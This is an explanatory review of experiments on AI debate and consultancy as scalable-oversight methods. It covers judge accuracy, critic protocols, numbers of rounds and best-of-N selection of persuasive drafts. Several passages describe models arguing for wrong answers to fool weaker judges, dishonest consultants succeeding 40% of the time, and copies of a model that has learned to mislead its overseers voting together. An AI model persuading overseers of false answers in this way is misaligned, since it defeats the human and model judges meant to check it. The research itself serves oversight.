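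When the judge saw only the answers and no speeches, its accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition. Answers alone significantly beat both kinds of debate on the programming tasks, and matched the best debate or consultancy format on the puzzles. The judge was more accurate with the stronger models' help than alone, but the gain came from seeing their answers. Getting two answers without speeches takes two calls to the stronger model, while a two-proposer debate takes six.

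Debate reduced the judge's accuracy most when both speakers were wrong. In the programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers, the judge accepted 30% of the wrong programs when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both programs were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate. Elasky and Nakasako think that when two confident speakers answer each other's objections, it seems that one of them must be right. Compared with showing the answers alone, consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts and debate changed 21%, and 76% of debate's changes were for the worse.

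Both programs were right in 82% of rounds, so at most 18% can have had two wrong programs, and this gap could lower overall accuracy by no more than about nine points. The gap would matter more on harder tasks.

Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the tests. In February, Elasky and Nakasako blamed credulous judges, but three months later Elasky and colleagues attributed the 90% figure to faults in the benchmark. The instructions for one task specify a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. A range from 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten values, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten. The judge accepted them, but they failed the test, so the verdicts counted as errors.

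A broken test fails every correct program, so these faults are concentrated in the cases where both speakers seem to be wrong. The February team had already found broken tests in 171 of the original 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. The later audit flagged problems in 646, so the first repair probably missed many.

Bad tests cannot explain all six significant losses, however. Four of the eight two-proposer comparisons used ARC-AGI puzzles, where an answer is right only if it matches the target grid, so at least two of the losses came from those puzzles. The 11% is a poor estimate of how badly debate misleads a judge, but the finding that an exchange can hurt is better supported.

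### A critic in place of a second proposer

The team then dropped the second proposer because debaters had no reason to engage with each other when the judge scored each only on its own answer. In the May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues compared open consultancy with a debate that adds a critic, which can agree with the proposer. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI.

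*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the team's own account of the study, describes a case where the critic changed the judge's verdict. The problem was to build a tree, a branching network of *n* points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if *s* was smaller than *n*, but the true minimum is 2*n* − 1. On its own, the judge worked through the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and an input that breaks the program, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the sum cannot be less than 5. The judge checked this and rejected the program.

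Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1. For each kind of answer, correct and incorrect, they calculate

F1 = 2 · *precision* · *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*),

and then take the average of the two. For correct answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Plain accuracy flatters a judge who accepts everything: if 61% of the answers are correct, such a judge is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

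A commenter on the team's post objected that the measure might itself favour debate, because it rewards judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. Judges guessing at random, but accepting as many answers as the real ones did, would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference of about one point. They also published the differences in plain accuracy, in the June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*:

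| Task | Debater and judge | Debate's gain in macro-F1, points | Debate's gain in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 |

The gains are significant on both measures for the first three pairs and on neither measure for the last two. The accuracy gains are smaller but still substantial, so the effect isn't due to the choice of measure.

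The wording of the judge's instructions accounts for part of debate's 14-point gain over consultancy on code. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to build its own check. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774 and debate only from 0.833 to 0.847, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. They regard this as the more reliable estimate for that pair, and it is the low end of their reported range of 7 to 16 points.

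### What the two-consultant control compared

The gains from adding a critic might come from the extra computation alone, so Elasky and colleagues also ran double consultancy on the two Qwen pairs, with the judge ruling on both consultants' answers. In the body of the paper, they state that doubling the computation does not close the gap with debate, and they report two differences, +0.021 (p = 0.24) and −0.056 (p = 0.003).

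The appendix defines these figures as double consultancy minus single consultancy, so neither the figures nor their p-values compare either protocol with debate. For the larger pair, adding a second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, which is not a significant difference. For the smaller pair, it lowered macro-F1 significantly, from 0.694 to 0.638.

The evidence that computation doesn't explain the gain has to come from the larger pair, because debate did no better than consultancy with the smaller one. With the larger pair, debate scored 0.833 on almost the same problems, 0.116 more than double consultancy. Elasky and colleagues did not test that difference, but it is probably real. Single consultancy scored nearly the same in the main experiment (0.692) as in this one (0.695), and the 95% interval for the effect of adding a second consultant has an upper limit of +0.056. An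 improvement of that size would still leave debate ahead by about 0.08.

The double consultancy control covers only one model pair on one task, and Elasky and colleagues call it preliminary. They did not run it on the logic puzzles, where two of the three clear gains occurred. They also did not report it for the larger pair under the simpler prompt. That prompt closed half of debate's lead without extra calls. Rewording the instructions raised single consultancy's score by about eight points, while adding a second consultant raised it by about two.

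Counting one call for each answer, each opening verdict by the critic and each speech gives the following costs for the larger pair, all under the original prompt:

| What the judge reads | Calls to the stronger model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 0.661 |
| One answer and the critic's opening | 2 | 0.846 |
| Single consultancy | 3 | 0.692 |
| Double consultancy | 6 | 0.717 |
| Debate | 6 | 0.833 |

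The purpose of the extra calls matters far more here than their number. A critic's single opening helped the judge far more than a second consultant that made three calls. The calls vary in length, so the table is only a rough guide to compute.

### Why a check can be worth more than another answer

A consultant uses its first call to solve the problem again, whereas a critic uses it to check an existing solution. Models are usually better at checking than at solving. Across the five pairs, the stronger model solved 60–74% of the problems alone and scored 76–91% when it assessed an answer. A second solution can also make the judge's task harder, since the judge then has two programs to assess, each with its own advocate.

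However, this advantage in checking existed in every pair, including those where debate did not help. Elasky and colleagues found that the gains depended on whether the critic assessed the answer better than the judge did from the answer alone. The critic's margin was 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair and slightly negative for gpt-oss. Because they tested only five pairs, they treat this relationship as a hypothesis.

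The judge also has to check what the critic tells it. In one gpt-oss case, the critic used its extra computation to find a real error and pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, invented a special case for *n* = 0 that the program did not contain, and accepted the answer. In reviews of correct verdicts, this judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic and in only 16–31% with one.

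Even where debate works, the judge may mainly be copying a better assessor. For the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own. In the June version of the post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Problems that fool a critic are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. Still, they suspect that the judge is mostly rubber-stamping, although it had run its own check in 98% of the correct verdicts they reviewed. Both could be true if the judge checks only superficially and tends to reach the same verdict as the critic.

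The same commenter called the format a "scaffolded grader" because a critic free to agree is not an adversary. That description is fair, and the critic's freedom to agree limits what the study can show about opposition. The study shows that a second model can be useful without having to oppose the first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the protocol in which the two experts cooperate beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Both protocols have a second speaker and an exchange, so neither feature can explain the difference.

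### When the answer alone is the better baseline

Debate can also beat consultancy because consultancy is bad for the judge. The answer-only format reveals this, and it matters most in the mathematics problems that Elasky and colleagues added in June:

| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
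| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The proposer's speeches lowered the score for all three pairs. For gpt-oss, debate scored five points higher than consultancy in plain accuracy, a significant difference, but its macro-F1 was no higher than with the answer alone. The critic seems to have undone the harm from the proposer's advocacy, which took five more calls. For the smaller Qwen pair, both protocols scored below the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues give no significance tests for these comparisons, so the small differences may be noise.

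The larger Qwen pair gained about five points from debate on mathematics, compared with the answer alone. The gains were much bigger on the logic puzzles, from 0.719 to 0.906 with the Gemini models and from 0.621 to 0.773 with Claude. The critic therefore helped in those cases. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings of models and tasks, but comparing it only with consultancy would have overstated how often the judge needed a debate.

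### Spending the calls on a vote

A stricter rival to a second speaker is to ask the stronger model for several independent answers and take the most common one. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and there are only two options, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.7 this is 78%, and with five answers it is 84%. None of the models reads another's work, and no judge is involved.

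Researchers first made this comparison for a different method, multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. This uses many more calls than a single answer, so an improvement over one answer is weak evidence that the debate itself helps. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared debate with a plain vote on grade-school mathematics, using the same number of responses for each, and the plain vote did better. Their model was GPT-3.5, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but the objection still applies. The title of the 2026 study that equalises requested thinking tokens gives its finding: *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*.

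These results are evidence against spending compute on conversation between models when the aim is only a better answer. They apply only partly to oversight, because nobody in those experiments has to decide whether to trust the models. Arnesen and colleagues also distinguish using debate to get extra reasoning out of a model from testing whether a judge can rule on debates between models stronger than itself.

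Voting removes random errors but not shared ones. On a question where the model is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further. Copies of a model that has learned to mislead its overseers might all vote for the same false answer, and scalable oversight is meant for that situation. In assigned debate, a vote would not make sense because the experimenter has told one of the two speakers to defend the wrong answer.

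When the speakers are free to choose their answers, a majority vote over answers sampled from one model shows how accurate the same compute would be without a judge. Before its self-play training, Arnesen and colleagues' debate model answered 66% of the questions correctly. If its errors were independent, three votes would raise that to 73% and five to 78%, close to the judge's 77% after a debate of four speeches. Samples from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the vote would probably be less accurate than these figures. Neither their study nor the two from 2026 includes such a vote as a baseline, so whether debate would beat it is unknown.

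In the critic format, the natural version is a vote among checkers. Six calls would cover one answer and five independent critics, and the judge could see either the critics' reasons or only how many of them agreed. If the bare count helped as much as a debate, the benefit would come from the stronger model's repeated assessments, not from the speakers' arguments. The critics should preferably come from different model families because, as another commenter pointed out, models from the same family may miss the same errors. All of Elasky and colleagues' pairs kept proposer, critic and judge within one family. A bare count would give the judge nothing to test for itself, whereas the critic of the tree program supplied an input that the judge could work through.

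## How many rounds, and who ends them

An experimenter can fix the number of rounds in advance or let the judge decide when to stop. A fixed number makes it easy to give debate and consultancy the same number of rounds. When the judge decides, the number of rounds is also a result, and a protocol can do well by needing fewer. Most experiments with model judges use a fixed number, usually two or three. Michael and colleagues used human judges and let them decide when to stop.

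### Sessions that the judge ends

Nineteen people at New York University, including twelve undergraduates on the debate team, took turns as speakers and judges in this experiment. Each session began with the judge estimating how likely each answer was. The two debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, and then the judge, the first debater and the second debater took turns. On each turn, the judge could ask questions and had to give new probabilities, which the debaters saw. The judge then either ended the session or asked for another round. Consultancies worked the same way, with the length limits doubled for the single speaker.

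A leaderboard ranked the judges by their average score, although their pay did not depend on it. The score for a session was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is immediately certain of the right answer scores 0, and one who stops at 50% scores −1. Confident mistakes are expensive: giving the right answer only 5% scores −4.3 before any penalty.

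The penalty for another round is small, at about 0.05. A judge who has put 80% on the right answer makes up for it if that figure rises to about 83%, because log₂(0.83/0.80) is about 0.05. But the judge does not know which answer is right and has to allow for the chance that new arguments will point the other way. Suppose a well-calibrated judge at 80% expects to end another round at either 90% or 70%, with equal chances. The round would improve the expected score by 0.047, slightly less than the penalty.

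Michael and colleagues did not penalize debaters for length because they worried that a debater who expected to lose might then argue badly on purpose to lose sooner.

With human speakers, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). The researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the team introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over that period.

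Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often in consultancy when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

### How much shorter the debates were

Michael and colleagues also describe debate as more efficient. They report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much evidence from the story. The 68% matches the ratio of rounds, but a round of debate contained more text than a round of consultancy. Multiplying the published averages gives a rough estimate of the text in a whole session with human speakers:

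| Average per session | Debate | Consultancy | Debate relative to consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 68% |
| Characters written by speakers | 3,560 | 4,020 | 89% |
| Characters of new quotation | 980 | 1,610 | 61% |
| Remaining characters | 2,580 | 2,410 | 107% |

These totals are approximate because speeches may have been shorter in longer sessions. But the quotation figures are consistent with a separate finding that debates revealed 3.5% of the average story and consultancies 5.8%.

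By this estimate, debates contained about a tenth less text than consultancies, not a third less. The difference came entirely from quotation, and the speakers' own words took up slightly more space in debates. Consultants used two thirds of their doubled limit, while debaters used 88% of theirs. The table excludes the judges' writing, which probably lengthened consultancies more because they had more rounds.

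Debate's higher accuracy therefore cannot be due to a longer transcript, and debate judges also saw less of the story. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted so much because judges had little other reason to believe them. In a debate, even a claim without a quotation gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

Judges averaged −0.89 points in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Debates had 1.3 fewer rounds on average, which accounts for only 0.065 of the 0.35-point gap. The rest comes from judges giving better final probabilities in debates. The consultancy judges would have scored higher by answering 50% and stopping immediately. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for extra rounds, but the penalty was at most 0.20 over four rounds, and removing it would still leave an average of about −1.04. Overconfident mistakes are the more likely reason,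 since judges tended to be overconfident in consultancies.

### Stopping too early

Judges sometimes ended debates too early. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, they decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, they switched to the other answer and ended the session without letting anyone respond to their new reasoning. The figures for consultancy were 8% and 4%.

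Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first and after any change of mind by the judge, or rewarding correct verdicts more. Stopping at those two points accounts for about eight of the roughly 24 wrong debate verdicts. Requiring the extra rounds could therefore have raised accuracy from 84% to at most about 90%, and would have made debates longer. Letting judges stop when they liked probably lowered accuracy more in debate than in consultancy, while making debate look quicker.

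Experimenters also cannot measure how much an extra round improves accuracy by comparing sessions that the judge ends. Judges tend to stop early on easy questions, so short sessions may be more accurate than long ones even if every additional round helps. A better method is to run a fixed number of rounds and record the judge's probabilities after each. The experimenter can then work out when different stopping rules would have ended the session and how accurate the verdicts would have been.

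Fixing the number of rounds also has a drawback, because a debater who knows which round is last can make a false claim in it without risking a reply. In an open-ended session the judge might always ask for another round, which Michael and colleagues think discourages lying. They contrast their results with earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues, in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about similar texts. But in those experiments the judges could not question the debaters and had 90 seconds to look through the text themselves, so the open ending may not explain the difference. Experimenters could still discourage some lying with a fixed number of rounds if they didn't announce the number.

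### Fixed numbers of rounds

Khan and colleagues ran both protocols for up to six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the speaker. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate as a judge in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round.

Consultancy improved with more rounds. Judges became less willing to believe the consultant, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy in assigned consultancy depends on the gap between how often judges believe right and wrong consultants, so their trust in the wrong ones must have fallen more. Khan and colleagues think that asking more questions made the judge less deferential.

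They infer from the debate results that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as rounds go on. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo rate candidate speeches, its ratings fell over successive rounds for the wrong side and rose for the right side. Both results could hold if individual speeches become easier to tell apart while the growing transcript becomes harder to judge as a whole.

Khan and colleagues still chose three rounds for their other experiments, because that was the fewest that let debaters criticise each other and then defend themselves. They also wanted to prevent the early stops of the New York experiment. Human judges may have more use for extra rounds than models do. Of the 16 human judges who gave feedback, 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first.

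Other studies found little effect in either protocol. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut three rounds to one. Letting the second debater answer the first within the same round, rather than having both write simultaneously, also made no significant difference, even though it gives the second debater the last word.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compared two turns with four on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They measured how much better a speaker scores by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored 1.38 with two turns and 1.42 with four when speeches were simultaneous, and went from 1.39 to 1.37 when they alternated. Consultancy fell from 0.35 to 0.33 when the consultant spoke first and from 0.37 to 0.28 when the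 judge spoke first. They report that the number of turns had no significant effect. The improvement that Khan and colleagues' judges showed in longer consultancies may therefore depend on the task or the judge.

Results differ again when models revise their own answers and then vote, without a judge. In a pilot with 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that most of the gain in accuracy came between the first and fourth rounds. In this setup, an extra round gives every model a chance to correct itself. Debaters with assigned answers must keep defending them, so extra rounds can help only by changing the judge's mind.

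### Removing the later speeches

In their May 2026 study of code and logic problems, Elasky and colleagues tested debates and consultancies in which the judge sees only the openings. In a full debate, the critic assesses the proposer's answer, and then both speakers give two speeches. In the short debate, the judge sees only the answer and the critic's first assessment, and in the matching short consultancy, only the answer.

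For the three pairs of models where debate helped, the later speeches left 94–99% of the judge's verdicts unchanged:

| Debater and judge | Debate verdicts unchanged by later speeches | Debate's lead, openings only | Debate's lead, all speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 96.3% | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 99.2% | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.1% | +14.0 | +15.7 |
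| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 93.6% | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | +2.3 | −0.2 |

The leads are in points of macro-F1.

These percentages may understate how much the later speeches matter in a real dispute. The critic was free to agree with the proposer and did so in 68–82% of debates, depending on the pair, which left nothing to rebut. For the larger Qwen pair, the critic disagreed in about 220 of 976 debates, and the later speeches changed 36 verdicts. They therefore changed at most about one in six of the disputed verdicts. Some of the 36 changes came in undisputed debates, where the judge reported a nonexistent bug in a program that both speakers had correctly accepted.

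The changes also did little to improve accuracy. The error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair. For the smaller pair, the later speeches changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting the answer to accepting it, but the error rate fell by only 0.2 points.

This result supports using a single criticism to label answers with little effort, but it does not show that judges can do without refutation. The critic's first assessment already responds to the proposer's answer, whereas a simultaneous debate cut to one round contains no replies.

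The number of rounds can also change the size of debate's lead. For the larger Qwen pair, the lead was 18.5 points with openings only and 14.0 with all the speeches, partly because the consultant's speeches raised consultancy's score. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, extra rounds helped consultancy but not debate, so a one-round comparison would favour debate more than a six-round one. With a weak judge, extra rounds would shrink the lead by both lowering debate's score and raising consultancy's. Giving both protocols three rounds treats them equally, but three may be close to the best number for one and not for the other.

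### Why more rounds should help in theory

The theoretical case for debate is a reason not to limit its rounds to match consultancy. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes that case using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The paper replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

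On its own, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one speaker may supply evidence, the judge can also solve problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check once found. An opponent's reply lets the judge decide whether some claim survives every possible objection, and each further reply adds one more layer of claim or objection. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

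Suppose two debaters disagree about whether White can force a win in a board game within a limited number of moves. There are far too many possible games for the judge to examine, but the debaters can play one, making a move in each speech, and the judge only has to check who won. If White can force a win and both debaters play perfectly, the debater arguing for White will win. If the debate stops after three moves, the judge has to assess an unfinished game.

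In this model, a consultancy gains nothing from more rounds if the judge's questions are predictable, because the consultant could answer them all in its first speech. But Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a judge who can ask random questions needs only one speaker to solve any problem in PSPACE, given enough rounds. The theory is therefore a reason not to cut rounds from either protocol merely to make the round counts equal.

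Optimal play is a demanding assumption because the debater arguing for White needs a winning answer to whatever the opponent does, and finding one may take an enormous search. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original argument lets the honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest debater who can use exponentially many.

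### Why the experiments found so little benefit

One possible reason is that the questions were too easy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that the theory predicts a benefit from more turns only on harder classes of problem, and grade-school mathematics may not need a long chain of objections. One well-chosen quotation can also settle many questions about a hidden story. The flat results do not test the theory on problems where it predicts a large effect.

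The debaters may also have made poor use of the extra rounds. In the New York experiment, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges scored GPT-4 at 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, and human debaters at 2.5. Another round between such debaters adds text but few new facts or objections. Kenton and colleagues regard their flat result as a mildly bad sign for debate as a training method, but suggest that trained models might learn to use later rounds to attack what the opponent said earlier.

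*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward. The experiment compared one turn by a single speaker, two turns in which a second speaker responds, and three turns in which the first speaker then replies. With a deliberately weakened judge, verdicts stayed most reliable during training and accuracy on validation problems was highest with three turns, and both were lowest with one. Three turns with the weakened judge gave nearly the same accuracy as two turns with the ordinary judge.

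In Khan and colleagues' study, by contrast, weak judges got worse in longer debates between models that had not been trained for debate. Training may explain the difference, but the tasks and judges differed too. Each added turn also gave the judge more text and used more computation from the stronger model, so the benefit of extra turns may not come from the exchange itself.

### The same number of words in more rounds

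Adding rounds without shortening the speeches makes the transcript longer. At the limits Khan and colleagues used elsewhere, a one-round debate can run to 300 words and a six-round debate to 1,800. If accuracy stays flat, replies may be helping while the extra length confuses the judge. If accuracy rises, the judge may just have seen more evidence.

A cleaner test would keep the total at 1,800 words and divide it differently:

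| Rounds | Words per debate speech | Words per consultancy speech | Rounds in which debaters can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1,800 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 600 | 2 |
| 6 | 150 | 300 | 5 |

None of the papers above reports keeping the total constant in this way. For instance, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues set a word limit for each argument, so four turns allowed twice as much text as two.

In theory, a debate with a small, fixed number of rounds can solve only the lower layers of problems in PSPACE, even with long speeches, whereas a debate with many short speeches can solve all of them. This assumes that the layers are different, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. In an online discussion of *AI safety via debate*, a commenter pointed out that if debaters can make only short statements of fixed length, the number of rounds has to grow with the size of the question and answer.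 In practice, an experimenter can divide the words into only so many speeches, because each speech needs room for a quotation and an argument.

Running double consultancy with the same three divisions would show whether any gain depends on the replies. If double consultancy produces the same gain, the speakers may be benefiting from returning to the story several times, or the judge may find short speeches easier to compare.

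If the judge gives a verdict after every round, the experiment also needs a condition in which the judge reconsiders without reading anything new. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), panels of model judges discussed their verdicts, and most of the shift towards agreement happened in the first round. Asking the judges to reconsider without seeing one another's views produced about 80% of that first-round shift. Accuracy barely changed, so the growing agreement didn't show that discussion had helped the judges find the right answer.

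Even with equal word counts, the computation would differ, because the two debaters write two speeches in the one-round version and twelve in the six-round version. An experimenter could match the computation too by having the debaters write extra drafts of the longer speeches in the one-round version.

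## Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts

In best-of-N, a scoring model keeps the most persuasive of N drafts. Extra drafts can be used to equalise compute without lengthening the transcript, but they also change the speeches the judge sees. More persuasive speeches can help the judge in a debate but mislead the judge in a consultancy, so debate's lead can depend on N even when both protocols use the same N.

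### From drafts to a finished speech

In Khan and colleagues' experiments with best-of-N, every debate speech went through five steps:

1. The debater wrote N drafts.
2. A program removed the debater's private reasoning and checked the quotations against the story.
3. The program added each draft to the transcript, next to a dummy speech for the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
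4. A scoring model, which could not see the story, read each version and chose between answers A and B. The draft's score was the logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the debater's answer.
5. The program put the draft with the highest score into the real debate and discarded the others.

The debates needed a dummy because both debaters wrote at the same time, so the opponent's real speech did not exist yet. Almost any competent draft looks convincing next to an opponent who offers no evidence. Khan and colleagues print two drafts arguing that a story's narrator does not see a character called Gorb as a hero. Their scores correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4% that this answer is correct. Both scores strongly favored the debater's answer, but only the higher-scoring draft could enter the debate.

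The dummy comes from earlier work at Anthropic. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes it as a simplification that worked quite well. A closer match to a real contest would be to write N drafts for each side, pair every draft with every opposing draft, and keep the ones that won most often. With sixteen drafts a side, that takes 256 pairings, compared with 32 scores when each draft faces the dummy. However, scoring against the dummy gives an opening speech little credit for anticipating what a real opponent might say.

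### Why selection stands in for training

Researchers are interested in debate mainly as a training method, in which the judge's verdicts would reward speakers for winning. Training is expensive, so most experiments use best-of-N to get a preview. Reinforcement learning usually looks for a model that maximises

*average reward* − *β* · *KL*,

where *KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's outputs have drifted from the original model's, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. Best-of-N also raises the reward at the price of some drift, but without changing the model. If the scoring model resembles the judge, the selected speeches give some idea of what a speaker trained to persuade that judge would write.

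Radhakrishnan tested two methods on debaters built from Claude 2: training them, and choosing the most persuasive of N drafts. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training and with larger N, and the gains were additive when he combined the two methods.

Selection is a limited substitute for training. It can only pick speeches that the model already writes, and it picks them one at a time, so it cannot favor an opening that helps only two rounds later. Elasky and Nakasako note that choosing among speeches cannot improve the solution a speaker is defending, whereas training could. Elasky and colleagues also caution that accurate labels do not guarantee that a model trained on them will improve.

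### How far selection moves the speeches

The standard formula for the drift caused by best-of-N is

*KL* ≤ log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*.

Each draft the model might write has a rank *u*, the share of possible drafts that score lower. For a single random draft, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *N* drafts, high values are more common, and a draft at rank *u* is *Nu*^(*N*−1) times as likely to appear as it is with a single draft. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected drafts. The average of log *u* for these drafts is −1/*N*, so the divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*.

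Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this value, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of drafts increases.

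The bound should be close to the true value for whole speeches. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2*N*(*N* − 1)*δ*, where *δ* is the probability of the model's most likely output. At *N* = 16 that is 480*δ*, which should be small because any exact wording of a hundred-word speech is normally extremely improbable.

They also prove that the selected draft beats a fresh random draft at most *N*/(*N* + 1) of the time, by the scoring model's own ranking. For the values of N in these experiments, the two limits are:

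| N | Maximum drift per speech, in nats | Maximum win rate against one random draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97% |

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. At 0.64 nats, selection makes a typical selected speech about 1.9 times as likely to appear, and at 1.84 nats about 6.3 times as likely.

Divergence adds up over successive speeches. With best-of-16, it can reach 11.0 nats over the six speeches of a three-round debate and 5.5 nats over the three speeches of a consultancy. Using the same N for both therefore allows twice as much divergence in the debate transcript.

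Limits on turns and argument length do not account for how persuasive a speech is to the judge. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-3.5-Turbo using the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts debated GPT-3.5-Turbo using a single draft. The debater with sixteen drafts won 77% of the verdicts when the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which had also scored the drafts. It won 73% when the judge was Claude 2.1 and 64% when the judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo.

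### The same N with opposite effects

Khan and colleagues varied the model, N and the use of critiques to produce debaters of different strengths. They rated the debaters in a tournament, then had each one debate a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Debaters had an advantage when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive.

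In consultancy, by contrast, raising N helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models, after training on human feedback, were already good at defending correct answers but bad at defending false ones, so selection could improve the false arguments more. A larger set of drafts might include a new way to deceive the judge.

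Part of this decline follows from arithmetic. In assigned consultancy, accuracy is ½ + ½(*t* − *f*), where *t* and *f* are the shares of right and wrong consultants whom the judge believes. Let *w* be the average of the two, which is the consultants' overall win rate. Since *t* cannot exceed 1,

accuracy ≤ 3/2 − *w*.

If consultants persuade the judge 80% of the time, accuracy is at most 70%, and if they always succeed, it is exactly 50%. Making consultants more persuasive must therefore eventually lower accuracy, whatever the judge does. A debate between two copies of a model has no such limit, because exactly one copy wins each debate.

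Arithmetic does not explain why accuracy rose in debate. It may have risen because a better draft for the right answer contains evidence that also exposes the opponent's false claims. A consultant defending the wrong answer never faces that evidence. Khan and colleagues did not test this explanation. The pattern is also not universal, since Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy on questions from the same source.

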